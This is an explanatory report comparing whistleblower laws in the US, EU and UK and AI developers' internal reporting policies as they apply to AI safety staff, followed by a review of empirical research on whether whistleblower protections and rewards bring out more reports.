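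Under SB 53, an employee can use her company's anonymous internal channel if she acts in good faith, but the law protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for her belief. LawAI points out that someone with an honest but weakly supported worry could use the channel properly, have her identity exposed, and have no claim if the company retaliated.

Protection also doesn't ensure that anyone will fix the problem. The researcher might keep her job, but the company might still release the model. LawAI found that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a catastrophic risk that breaks no law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such a risk.

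### New York's RAISE Act

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, has no whistleblower section, but the state's general whistleblower law, Labor Law section 740, already covers much of what one would add. It protects employees, former employees and many individual contractors who report an illegal act or a practice they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A risk of serious harm to one person can be enough, so the danger doesn't have to threaten 50 people.

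An employee in New York can therefore report the weak safeguards as a danger, while a colleague doing the same job in San Francisco might need to identify a legal violation. New York's law protects only reports to supervisors and public bodies. An employee must generally make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before she goes to the authorities, though there are exceptions, including for an imminent and serious danger.

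### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. Its first co-sponsors came from both parties and included Chris Coons, a Democrat. The bill would protect AI workers throughout the United States who report either of two kinds of problem. The first is a security lapse that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art AI system. The second, which the bill calls an "AI violation", is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

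The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors at any company engaged in commerce. They could report to a regulator, the Attorney General, a law enforcement agency, Congress, or someone in the company with authority to act. Employers could not blacklist them for reporting. Many workers in Movchan's survey said they stayed silent because of the threat of blacklisting. A worker who won her case would get her job back, twice her lost pay, and her legal costs. No contract or arbitration clause could take away these rights.

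Gitau and colleagues support the bill but object to the words "appropriately respond", which don't appear in the Whistleblower Protection Act, the law for federal employees. Under this wording, a worker would have to show both that a danger existed and that the company had handled it badly. The company could call almost any action, such as opening an internal review, an appropriate response.

The problem is worst for an employee's first report. When the researcher first tells her manager about the weak safeguards, the company has not had a chance to respond, so it has not failed to respond. Read literally, the bill might protect her second complaint but not her first. A court could avoid this result by treating the launch schedule or the lack of earlier tests as the failure, but she would be relying on an interpretation no court has adopted.

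Gitau and colleagues propose several other changes:

- The bill should cover breaches of state AI laws. As written, it doesn't protect someone merely for reporting that her company has broken SB 53.
- It should cover outside evaluators, who may work for a testing organisation that has no paid contract with the developer.
- It should count equity as part of what a worker has lost, because courts disagree about whether unvested shares qualify.
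- It should stop employers from using a foreign worker's visa against her.
- It should add fines of up to 1 per cent of a company's worldwide annual revenue for each violation.
- It should protect public disclosure when other reports have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent.

The change on equity could matter more to AI staff than double pay. Suppose the researcher earns $500,000 a year, spends a year out of work and loses $2 million of unvested shares. Double pay would bring her $1 million. If the court ignored the shares and did not reinstate her, she would still be $1.5 million worse off than if she had kept her job. A fine of up to 1 per cent of revenue would also change the company's calculation. For Anthropic, whose 2025 revenue was $4.6 billion, the fine would be up to $46 million.

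The bill has support but has made little progress. In *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Senator Chuck Grassley's office publicised a letter from 22 groups to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for the bill. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, last updated in June 2026, still listed the bill in that committee, with no action since Grassley introduced it. That month he and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress passes almost every year. Neither version is known to have become law by early December 2026.

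Other federal proposals might help in different ways. The Great American AI Act, a broad bipartisan draft, includes whistleblower protections, which Sayidali and colleagues rate below Grassley's. Transformer's December 2026 article *The strongest AI bills yet* compared the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a Commerce Department regulator with power to block dangerous models. None was law on 4 December, so they did not yet protect anyone from retaliation.

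A federal AI safety bill could widen protection for whistleblowers even without a clause on them. If federal law required a safety test, skipping the test would be illegal, and California's section 1102.5 would protect an employee who reported it. The MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, could have this effect. The FRONTIER Act would do less to widen protection, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. In a September 2026 letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate for mandatory safety standards as a minimum. The coalition listed whistleblower protections among the "other important measures" that deserved attention, though binding standards would serve part of the same purpose.

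### European and British law

In the European Union, whistleblower protection is also tied to lawbreaking, but the law there covers more AI dangers. The 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws. Since 2 August 2026 those laws have included the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. A company that ignores a dangerous capability may therefore be breaking the law in the EU but not in the United States.

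The Directive covers employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and people who help a whistleblower, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer for the report. If a whistleblower shows that she made a report and then suffered harm at work, the court presumes retaliation and the employer must justify its action. The Directive also protects her if she goes public because the authorities took no appropriate action within three months (sometimes six), or because she reasonably believes the breach is an imminent or obvious danger to the public.

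The EU's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it anonymously, in any official EU language, and exchange messages with the office afterwards. For the tool's first eight months, the Directive didn't protect someone who reported only a breach of the AI Act. An OpenAI employee in San Francisco could also send a report to Brussels, but she would probably need a US law to protect her job.

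The UK's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 is closer to what many AI safety staff want. It protects a worker who reasonably believes that her disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show that someone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". She doesn't have to identify a broken law. The act covers many contractors and agency staff, and employers can't override it by contract. Because Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, the act applies to a large share of the people building the most capable models.

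The conditions are stricter for telling a regulator than for telling an employer, and stricter still for telling a newspaper. A worker who tells her employer needs only the reasonable belief. If she tells a regulator, it must be one the government has listed for the subject, and she must also reasonably believe that her information is substantially true. If she tells a newspaper, she must not be acting for personal gain, and speaking out must be reasonable in the circumstances. She usually also needs a further reason, such as having already told her employer or fearing that her employer will destroy the evidence. The rules are somewhat looser for an exceptionally serious danger.

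### Four disclosures compared

The table shows how these laws apply to four disclosures. It assumes the person reporting is an employee on the safety team of a large, publicly traded AI developer, she works where the law applies, and her belief is reasonable. The company had promised the skipped test in its published safety plan.

| Law | Public estimate of extinction risk | Skipped safety test, reported to a regulator | Misleading prospectus, reported to the SEC | Lawful but dangerous capability, reported to her manager |
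| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | No | Only as a fraud on investors, to a federal agency | Yes | No |
| Dodd-Frank | No | No | Yes, even at a private company | No |
| California, section 1102.5 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| SB 53 | No | Yes | Only if it misstates catastrophic risk | Yes, if the danger meets the definition |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not law) | No | Only if the company failed to respond to a serious danger | Probably, if the false statement concerns AI | Only if the company failed to respond appropriately |
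| EU Whistleblower Directive | No | Yes, if the AI Act required the test | No, because the SEC is not an EU authority | No |
| UK act of 1998 | Rarely | Yes, if the government has listed the regulator | Only under the stricter tests for outside recipients | Yes, if it endangers someone |

A public estimate of the risk gets the least protection because it alleges no breach and goes to everyone. Even the British act may not cover it, because courts there require a disclosure to contain enough specific facts, and a bare probability has few. When Evan Hubinger of Anthropic publicly put the risk of extinction above 10 per cent, he was relying on his employer's tolerance rather than on a whistleblower law. California separately bars employers from controlling their staff's political activities. This might help someone who campaigns for AI regulation, but no court is known to have applied it to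 a forecast of extinction.

An employee who reports a skipped test has much stronger protection in California, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published plans. If such a developer has promised a test in its plan, skipping it is illegal, even where it would otherwise be lawful. This gives developers an awkward incentive to promise fewer tests, because their employees then have fewer violations to report.

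US law gives the strongest protection to employees who report a misleading prospectus, because financial scandals led to these statutes. An employee who reports that her company exaggerated its sales to investors can rely on more than one law. One who tells her manager about a lawful but dangerous capability has only SB 53, which has a high threshold, unless she works in New York or Britain.

### Objections to wider protection

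Employers object that "danger" is too vague. A forged invoice is clearly illegal, but AI researchers disagree about whether today's models are dangerous at all. If a law protected every employee who believed something was dangerous, a company couldn't tell which complaints were protected. An employee might also describe an ordinary dispute over a launch date as a danger to the public.

Congress has used the phrase "substantial and specific danger" in whistleblower law for federal employees for decades. Sayidali and colleagues argue that courts have not required a catastrophe before someone may speak. *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010) concerned a police chief who had warned a newspaper that staff shortages made parks less safe. A federal appeals court considered how likely, how imminent and how serious the harm was. The researcher's recorded test results would meet those criteria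 better than a colleague's general dread of superintelligence. But judges have less experience assessing the likelihood of an AI disaster than that of a traffic accident, so the first few cases would still be hard to predict.

The *Chambers* case is also relevant to the fear of leaks, because federal employees can be protected when they tell the press about a danger, unless the information is classified or a statute forbids its release. Grassley's bill uses the same standard of danger but covers only reports to officials, Congress or managers, so it gives an employee no right to post attack prompts online. The SEC must generally keep a whistleblower's identity confidential. SB 53 puts no similar duty on California's Attorney General, a weakness that LawAI criticises.

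The concern about leaks is a stronger objection to the proposal to protect public disclosure as a last resort. An employee might go public because she thinks the authorities ignored her, when they are investigating quietly. A sensible version of the proposal could protect a public description of the danger but not details that would help an attacker.

Companies also fear bad-faith claims. An engineer who expects to lose his job for poor work could report a danger so that his dismissal looks like retaliation. The company can defeat that claim with clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway, such as poor reviews from before his report. Gitau and colleagues propose presuming retaliation for 90 days after a report, which would make this tactic more attractive but would also help honest employees whose managers leave no written evidence. British law offers a compromise.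 Since 2013, workers have not had to prove good faith to win, but a tribunal can reduce their compensation by up to a quarter if they acted in bad faith.

### Cases so far

No lawsuit under SB 53's whistleblower section is publicly known. This is weak evidence of how often companies retaliate, because the section had been in force for only eleven months by the start of December 2026 and its text does not prevent companies from sending disputes to private arbitration.

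The two best-known lawsuits by AI safety staff concern dismissals in September 2025, before SB 53 took effect, and both rely on complaints that older laws can cover. Robert Gruendel's case against Figure AI is about a robot that could injure people at work, a familiar subject for employment law. Devin Kim complained about bias at xAI, as Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* also reported. His complaints fit section 1102.5 more easily than a warning about a danger no law forbids, because discrimination can be illegal.

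OpenAI's dismissal of three employees in October 2026 could become the first major test of SB 53. People who worked on safety have a good argument that the law covered them. But if OpenAI punished them for speaking publicly or sharing information with outside researchers, as they say, SB 53 may not help, because it lists neither the public nor outside researchers among the recipients of protected disclosures. They would have a stronger claim if they had first raised a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53, with a manager or the authorities. OpenAI would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for mishandling information.

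## Company channels for raising concerns

Whistleblower laws cover only some of the dangers that worry AI researchers, but a company can agree to accept reports about any of them. OpenAI invites its staff to report any good-faith concern that its technology could harm customers, other people or society. The weak safeguards that the researcher found would easily qualify, although they fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Whether her report would do any good depends on who receives it and what they are free to do about it.

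### From report to outcome

An internal channel needs someone to receive reports, someone to check them, and rules about when to involve the board and what to tell the person who made the report. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (12 January 2026) is the most detailed public example. It has separate procedures for misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, and for "AI Safety Concerns", such as gaps in testing or weak protection against misuse.

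OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. A team without a conflict of interest gathers documents and interviews the people involved. The investigator then discusses the findings with human resources and decides the outcome with "the appropriate manager". The company may tell the board's Audit Committee if the allegations are serious. If the complaint was about retaliation, it may contact the employee again 30 to 45 days after closing the case.

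OpenAI prefers staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary working discussions, because judging them takes a lot of context. If that doesn't resolve a concern, an employee can go to the compliance team or use the Integrity Line, a hotline the team manages. The team consults experts and may pass the concern to senior leadership, an internal Safety Advisory Group, or the board's Safety and Security Committee. It can also conclude that the right people are already handling it.

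OpenAI tells staff that its review of a safety concern is not a formal investigation. The review is meant to check whether the right decision makers have enough information, so a launch with weak safeguards could pass if the responsible executives had read a researcher's results and gone ahead anyway. Only the misconduct procedure includes a 30-day update. For a safety concern, OpenAI promises to tell the employee when the review is over but sets no deadline.

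Users of OpenAI's hotline can stay anonymous and still answer follow-up questions. OpenAI says it cannot access the metadata that would identify them. But a report about a test that only three people ran would narrow the possible sources to those three. The signatories of the 2024 letter had asked for a "verifiably anonymous" process, and OpenAI's staff have no obvious way to verify that the hotline is anonymous.

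### Five companies' policies

Only two of these five companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, have published a whistleblowing policy. Anthropic's covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's plan for managing catastrophic risks. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI insiders, called the whistleblowing policy "partial" in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Anthropic has since added more ways to report and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. It has not published its broader policy on violations of law and company rules.

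Much of what outsiders know about the other three companies comes from their answers to surveys by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The table draws on OpenAI's policy and the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | What is public | Who may report | Concerns that count | Ban on retaliation | Going outside |
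| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Full policy | Staff, contractors and others who provide services | Misconduct, and any risk of harm from its technology | Yes, with penalties up to dismissal | Any authority, without telling OpenAI first |
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its safety plan | Current and former staff, contractors, research partners, suppliers | Breaches of the plan; under the private policy, also of law and company rules | Yes, with stated penalties | Authorities, independently of the internal process |
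| Google DeepMind | Google's general code of conduct | Staff and the extended workforce | Breaches of the code; private policies add detail | Yes | Authorities; the press as a last resort, under terms not in any public policy |
| Meta | Code of conduct and harassment policy | Current and former staff, contractors, research partners, suppliers | Breaches of law or its safety plan, and other credible safety concerns | Yes | Authorities |
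| xAI | A brief statement | No published list | No published list | Yes, according to a survey answer | Government agencies, about imminent threats to public safety |

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) lists Google DeepMind as having no public whistleblowing policy. Google had answered that it had one and pointed to its code of conduct, but the institute did not count the code because it gives general ways to raise concerns and leaves the details to internal documents.

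Meta is writing a separate procedure for reporting catastrophic risks and breaches of its AI safety plan. Staff will be able to report anonymously, but every report will go to an internal governance group, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. The Chief AI Officer could immediately delay a dangerous launch, but may also be the person most committed to launching on schedule.

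None of the published policies gives staff a general right to go to the press. OpenAI classes unauthorised disclosure to the media as misconduct. Its confidentiality agreements still bar current and former staff from revealing trade secrets, except in protected disclosures (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI mentions protection for going public only in an appendix for the European Union, where the law requires such protection in limited circumstances.

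### What SB 53 requires

California requires an anonymous internal channel at every large frontier developer, meaning one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under the text on FindLaw, safety staff must be able to use it if they believe in good faith that the company is creating a catastrophic risk or breaking SB 53. The company must:

- update the person who reported every month on the investigation and on what it has done in response;
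- share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom the report accuses;
- tell safety staff about their rights, through a permanent workplace notice or once a year in writing.

LawAI considers the quarterly report to the board especially useful because directors can see what worries staff and how managers responded. But the law sets no deadline for finishing an investigation. It also doesn't say who must investigate, so a company could give the job to someone who reports to the executive in charge of the launch.

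In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (January 2026), AIWI found no explicit commitment in OpenAI's policy to the monthly updates, quarterly reports or annual notice. OpenAI may do all three in practice. AIWI also thought the policy was more generous than SB 53 in one respect, because any employee can use the hotline, while the law requires a channel only for safety staff.

The public will learn little about how well company channels work. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, California's Attorney General must send the legislature and the governor periodic reports on disclosures by safety staff, but these cover only disclosures the Attorney General has reviewed. They would not include a complaint that a company mishandled and kept internal.

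### The campaign for published policies, and the scores

AIWI launched a campaign on 30 July 2025 to make AI companies publish their whistleblowing policies. The Whistleblowing International Network was one of more than 35 signatories (WIN, 2025). OpenAI was then the only leading developer with a public policy, which it had released in October 2024 after the scandal over its exit agreements.

AIWI's campaign grades companies on how much they publish about their reporting policies, not on how good those policies are. In its *AI Companies*, a company is at Level 0 if it only says it has a policy. To reach Level 1, it must publish the policy, including who investigates, how long it takes and how to appeal. At Level 2, it also publishes results, such as how many reports it received, what it did about them and how many of the people who reported later left. AIWI asks every company to reach at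 least Level 1, and none has reached Level 2. It argues that publishing wouldn't put a company at a competitive disadvantage, since a reporting procedure contains no trade secrets.

The Future of Life Institute also scores the content, rating each company from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria. These are drawn mainly from the international standard ISO 37002, guidelines from the International Chamber of Commerce and the EU Whistleblowing Directive, with extra criteria specific to AI. The overall score is the average of five category scores.

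| Category | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting channels and who may use them | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigations | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Checks on whether the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

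The gap between xAI and the rest is large enough to be meaningful, although a zero can mean only that the institute found no information. The order of the top three is much less meaningful. The institute gave OpenAI 0 for anonymous two-way reporting, even though OpenAI's policy plainly describes it. A 10 on that item alone would raise OpenAI's overall score to 5.6. OpenAI also received 0 for protecting reports to outside AI safety bodies and regulators, even though it tells staff they may take potentially catastrophic safety issues to California's Attorney General. Full marks on both items would raise its overall score to 6.1 and put it first.

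AIWI and the institute also disagree about whether OpenAI has a separate channel for complaints against senior executives. The institute gave OpenAI full marks for one, while AIWI found no separate process in the policy. Google DeepMind's score depends heavily on survey answers that outsiders can't compare with a published policy.

The row on whether the system works is the most worrying. The institute looked for measurements of results, staff training, secure records and independent audits. Meta scored 2 for its training, and the other four companies scored 0.

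A company can also have a good policy but a poor record. The Future of Life Institute called Meta's policy scores reasonable but undermined by its enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement. This refers to the case of Sarah Wynn-Williams, who faces fines of $50,000 for each breach. The institute suggests a standard for a healthy culture: an anonymised survey in which at least 70 per cent of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. None of the five companies is known to have published such a result.

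### Whether to report internally first

Reporting internally is often the quickest way to fix a problem. A manager can delay a launch the same afternoon, while a regulator would first have to understand the model. When a researcher reports a way to attack the model, colleagues may know of a filter that she doesn't, and her attack prompts stay inside the company. In its case studies of AI and technology whistleblowers, AIWI found that most had first raised their concerns internally and usually went outside after that failed.

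The main argument against relying on company channels is that whoever receives a report may share the interests of the people it criticises. Compliance staff and company lawyers work for the company, and many own its shares. The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group that AIWI quotes, generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially those run by a legal department, because company lawyers must act in the company's interest. AIWI adds that a promise in a company policy usually isn't legally enforceable unless the company explicitly makes it so.

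AIWI also cites research by Stephen Kohn and others that internal whistleblowers account for more than 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. If about 90 per cent of all whistleblowers report internally, this figure would not show that doing so carries extra risk. Among people who received SEC rewards in 2021, three-quarters had tried to raise their concerns internally first. The comparison is rough, since few whistleblowers receive a reward, but it suggests that much of the 90 per cent reflects how common internal reporting is.

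One insider said in AIWI's anonymous survey that using their company's channels for raising concerns would probably bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". Another found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedure. AIWI doesn't say how many people took part, so it's unclear how common these concerns are.

Suppose the researcher's company will release the model in 30 days, and a funding round that depends on the launch closes a week later. Her manager refuses to delay the release. On the second day she reports the weak safeguards to the compliance team, which follows OpenAI's timetable for handling misconduct reports.

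| Day | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | She reports to compliance |
| About 4 | Compliance acknowledges the report |
| 30 | The company releases the model |
| 32 | Her first update is due |
| 37 | The funding round closes |
| Up to about 92 | Directors receive the quarterly report, if SB 53 covers her concern |

The company could meet every deadline and still release the model before anyone had to answer her or tell the board. Even if SB 53 covered her finding, its monthly update would come too late.

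Her report can therefore stop the launch only if someone acts faster than the rules require. People sometimes do, as when OpenAI's safety team delayed Microsoft's investment in 2019. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about security in 2026 didn't get a delay, although they too had reached people with the power to order one.

A better policy would send any safety complaint about a scheduled launch to a committee of outside directors within days and require a written answer before the release. Those directors may own shares too, but they aren't responsible for shipping the product. Under current policies, the researcher has good reason to report internally first and set her own deadline, perhaps a week, before going to a regulator. OpenAI's staff may go to a regulator without telling the company. But she would lose some anonymity by reporting internally first, because her managers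 will probably guess who contacted the regulator.

### Help from outside the company

AIWI recommends that an employee talk to an independent lawyer before she escalates a serious concern. The lawyer can tell her which laws cover her report, read her equity agreement for terms that let the company take shares back, and help her keep records lawfully. AIWI's Contact Hub connects insiders with specialised nonprofits and lawyers who work for free, and its Defense Grants offer financial support. Psst.org, another nonprofit, supports whistleblowers across the technology industry.

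If she also needs a technical opinion, she can use AIWI's Third Opinion service to question independent experts anonymously, without revealing confidential information. She helps choose the experts. An expert could tell her whether splitting up a request is a known way to get past safeguards, but couldn't judge whether her company's filter would stop it without details she isn't allowed to share. If she shared them anyway, the company could dismiss her for breaking confidentiality.

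None of these services can release her from a non-disclosure agreement, give her legal protection that the law doesn't provide, or order a company to postpone a launch. A grant may pay for a lawyer, but is unlikely to replace $4 million of shares. With 30 days until the launch, even finding a lawyer uses up time she needs.

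## Whether protections and rewards bring out more information

A researcher who reports a danger can lose more than a lawyer or a small grant will replace. Governments have tried to reduce that loss by forbidding retaliation, limiting what contracts may ban and sometimes paying people for reports. No known published study has measured whether any of this makes AI staff report more. The best evidence concerns fraud and workplace misconduct in other industries. Most of it is American, because the United States both protects and pays whistleblowers, while the EU's directive only protects them, as Nyreröd and Spagnolo note in *A Fresh Look at Whistleblower Rewards*.

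### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009). They collected cases from shareholder lawsuits, removed those that looked frivolous, and read about 800 news articles on each remaining case to find out who first revealed it. Managers or directors revealed 64 of the frauds themselves. Employees revealed 17 per cent of the other 152, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, revealed 14.5 per cent, journalists and industry regulators 13 per cent each, auditors 10.5 per cent and the SEC 7 per cent.

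Employees revealed a much larger share of frauds where they could earn a reward. Under the False Claims Act, a US law against defrauding the government, a whistleblower can collect 15 to 30 per cent of the money the government recovers. Health-care companies get much of their revenue from the government, so their staff can use this law more often than most other employees. Employees revealed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care and 14 per cent in all other industries.

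Dyck and colleagues checked other explanations for the gap. Employees in regulated industries as a whole were no more likely to expose fraud, and differences in the number of management layers did not explain the gap. Frivolous lawsuits were also less common in health care than elsewhere, which is evidence against the fear that rewards mainly attract bad claims. But the percentages imply only about 17 health-care frauds, of which employees revealed about seven, so a few different cases could have changed the result a lot. The sample also excludes undiscovered frauds.

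Of the employees who gave their names, 82 per cent (about 14 out of 17) said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. Many said, "If I had to do it over again, I wouldn't".

### What happened when rewards rose

Health care differs from other industries in many ways besides rewards. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, avoided this problem by comparing courts. They collected more than 5,000 whistleblower lawsuits filed under the False Claims Act from 1994 to 2012. During those years, three appeals-court decisions increased what whistleblowers could expect to earn, but each decision bound only the lower courts in one region. They could therefore compare these courts with the rest of the country before and after each decision.

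Whistleblowers filed 6.9 per cent more lawsuits in the courts where rewards had risen. The Justice Department spent 36.5 per cent longer investigating the average case, and the shares of cases that it joined and that ended in a settlement each rose by about 3 per cent. This suggests that the extra money did not mainly attract weak claims, which the department would probably have dismissed quickly. Whistleblowers were also no less likely to have told their company first.

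In a 2019 draft, Dey and colleagues were more worried about weak claims, because only 30 per cent of the lawsuits ended in a settlement. Both findings can be right, since most claims may fail even though a larger reward doesn't make the average claim worse. The 6.9 per cent figure measures the effect of raising an existing reward. A reward for reporting AI dangers would be new, so its effect could be larger or smaller.

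The same study followed up to 1,168 of the whistleblowers for as long as ten years and compared them with colleagues of the same gender, similar age and similar position. The whistleblowers' annual income was $5,500 to $6,500 lower, a difference of up to 8.6 per cent. But they could expect a reward of about $140,000, enough to cover the larger loss for more than 21 years. Of 89 people whose careers the researchers traced online, 52 per cent moved to a job at least as good as the one they had left.

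These findings are less gloomy than those from the 17 named employees, and they come from a much larger sample. But the researchers used the median income of each person's neighbourhood, so they would have missed a pay cut that didn't make the person move house. Retaliation was still common. According to the whistleblowers' own lawsuits, employers fired them in more than a third of cases and took no action against them in 21 per cent. Employers opened an internal investigation in only 6 per cent.

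Rewards also vary widely around the average. Whistleblowers in three of the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, but the cases took five to ten years, so someone who needs to pay rent after a dismissal can't count on that money.

Rewards may also prevent misconduct, because executives know that any employee could profit by reporting them. Lee, whose research Chicago Booth summarised, estimated that state laws offering rewards cut the probability of accounting fraud at a company by 7 per cent, and that the SEC's reward programme had a similar effect. A successful programme could therefore produce fewer reports because there would be less misconduct to report.

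### The SEC's reward programme

The SEC runs the reward programme most relevant to AI staff today, since it covers lies to investors by private as well as listed companies. To earn an award, a whistleblower must volunteer original information that leads to an enforcement action with penalties of more than $1 million. The award is 10 to 30 per cent of what the SEC collects.

| Fiscal year, ending 30 September | Awards to individuals | Total | Average award |
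| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 47 | over $255 million | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | 48 | over $60 million | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | 65 | over $158 million | $2.4 million |

The 2024 figures come from the law firm Phillips & Cohen. Much of that year's total came from one award of about $98 million, which two people shared. The 2026 figures come from *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026), an article for another firm that represents whistleblowers. The article describes the SEC as increasingly stingy in making awards, although the total more than doubled in a year.

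Few tips lead to an award. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts about 27,000 tips, but two people sent about 12,000 of them. Everyone else sent about 15,000, compared with fewer than 11,000 the year before. In 2025 the SEC made awards in connection with 31 enforcement actions, or about one action for every 480 tips from everyone else. It turned down 275 award applicants.

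The report doesn't give the share of tips that lead to enforcement. That share is probably higher than one in 480, because a tip can help in a case with smaller penalties. Awards also come years after the tips that earned them, so the 31 actions mostly arose from earlier tips. But the share can't be very high, because the SEC (2026) filed only 348 enforcement actions of all kinds in fiscal 2026. Even if each had started with a different tip, and tips had stayed at 15,000, only about 2 per cent of tips would have led to action.

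The money for awards comes entirely from penalties that violators have paid. In 2025 one whistleblower earned an award for helping the SEC understand a complicated set of transactions, but received nothing at the time because the agency had not collected any money.

### Whether bans on retaliation work

Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protection for employees encouraged them to expose fraud. Before the act passed in July 2002, employees revealed 18 per cent of the frauds exposed by people other than managers and directors. Afterwards they revealed 13 per cent. The researchers suggested that a law protecting someone's current job does little to prevent hostility from colleagues or a stalled career, and is useless if the fraud bankrupts the company.

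However, this is weak evidence that such laws fail. Auditors became much more active in the same period, and their share rose from 6 to 24 per cent. Even if employees and everyone else apart from the auditors had exposed as many frauds as before, the auditors' extra cases would have reduced the employees' share from 18 to about 15 per cent, which is most of the fall. The data also end in 2004, when few employees had seen the law work. The Department of Labor dismissed most of the early complaints, which would not have reassured employees who looked at the law's record.

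The result shows that a ban on retaliation may achieve little if employees don't expect to win. AI researchers have the same problem with SB 53, whose whistleblower section is still untested.

### What workers said after states limited non-disclosure agreements

From 2019, California, Illinois and New Jersey barred employers from using non-disclosure agreements to hide unlawful conduct at work. In *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2026) used millions of reviews to study the laws' effect on Glassdoor, a website where people review their employers, focusing particularly on industries where such agreements are common.

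The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) reports that employers' average ratings fell by about 6 per cent, mostly because ratings fell at companies where they were already low. Reviews mentioned harassment 24 per cent more often. The section on an employer's faults grew about 8 per cent longer, while the section on its good points stayed the same length. Reviewers also became less likely to hide details about themselves, which suggests that they were less afraid. In a 2022 draft, Sockin and colleagues reported that work-related complaints to federal agencies had also risen, so the effect extended beyond the review website.

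The main difficulty is that the same state laws also strengthened protection against retaliation, as Sockin and colleagues acknowledged in a working paper. Nobody can tell how much of the change came from each part of the laws. People who review their employers online are also probably not typical of the workforce.

Newer research also suggests that protections bring out more information. Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025), in *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, found that after states weakened non-disclosure agreements, the business press published more articles about the affected companies, and the articles became more negative. Most of the increase was in news about legal problems and social responsibility rather than finance. Share prices reacted more strongly to these articles, so investors apparently learned something from them. The effect was concentrated in well-known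 companies with many employees, which describes Google better than a small AI start-up.

Companies may also behave better when staff can talk. In an early draft of *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that after states limited non-disclosure agreements, workplace safety improved and companies filled vacancies faster. If these findings hold up, they weaken the objection that these limits only hurt employers.

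### Internal reports, lawsuits and fines

Most staff report internally first, so it matters whether companies use what they hear. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies. The data came from NAVEX Global, which sells reporting systems. Companies that received more reports later faced fewer government fines and major lawsuits, and the amounts involved were smaller.

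*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), the researchers' post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, gives figures from an earlier version of the study. Companies where use of the system was one standard deviation higher, a fairly large difference, had 6.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4 per cent less in settlements. One explanation is that managers fixed problems before anyone sued. Another is that well-run companies both encourage reports and give people fewer reasons to sue, in which case a badly run company would gain little from more hotline reports.

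About 55 per cent of the reports made through these systems concerned human resources, such as harassment and discrimination, while 8.1 per cent concerned workplace safety and 0.7 per cent accounting. An AI company could therefore have a busy hotline and receive almost no reports about its models, which is a reason to publish the number of AI safety reports separately.

A reporting system could even do harm if the people it exposes go unpunished. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a laboratory experiment on systems that punish misconduct mildly and hesitantly, as usually happens in practice. Such systems can also create a false impression that a company obeys the rules. This is a particular risk with AI companies because outsiders can sometimes read their policies but can't see the results.

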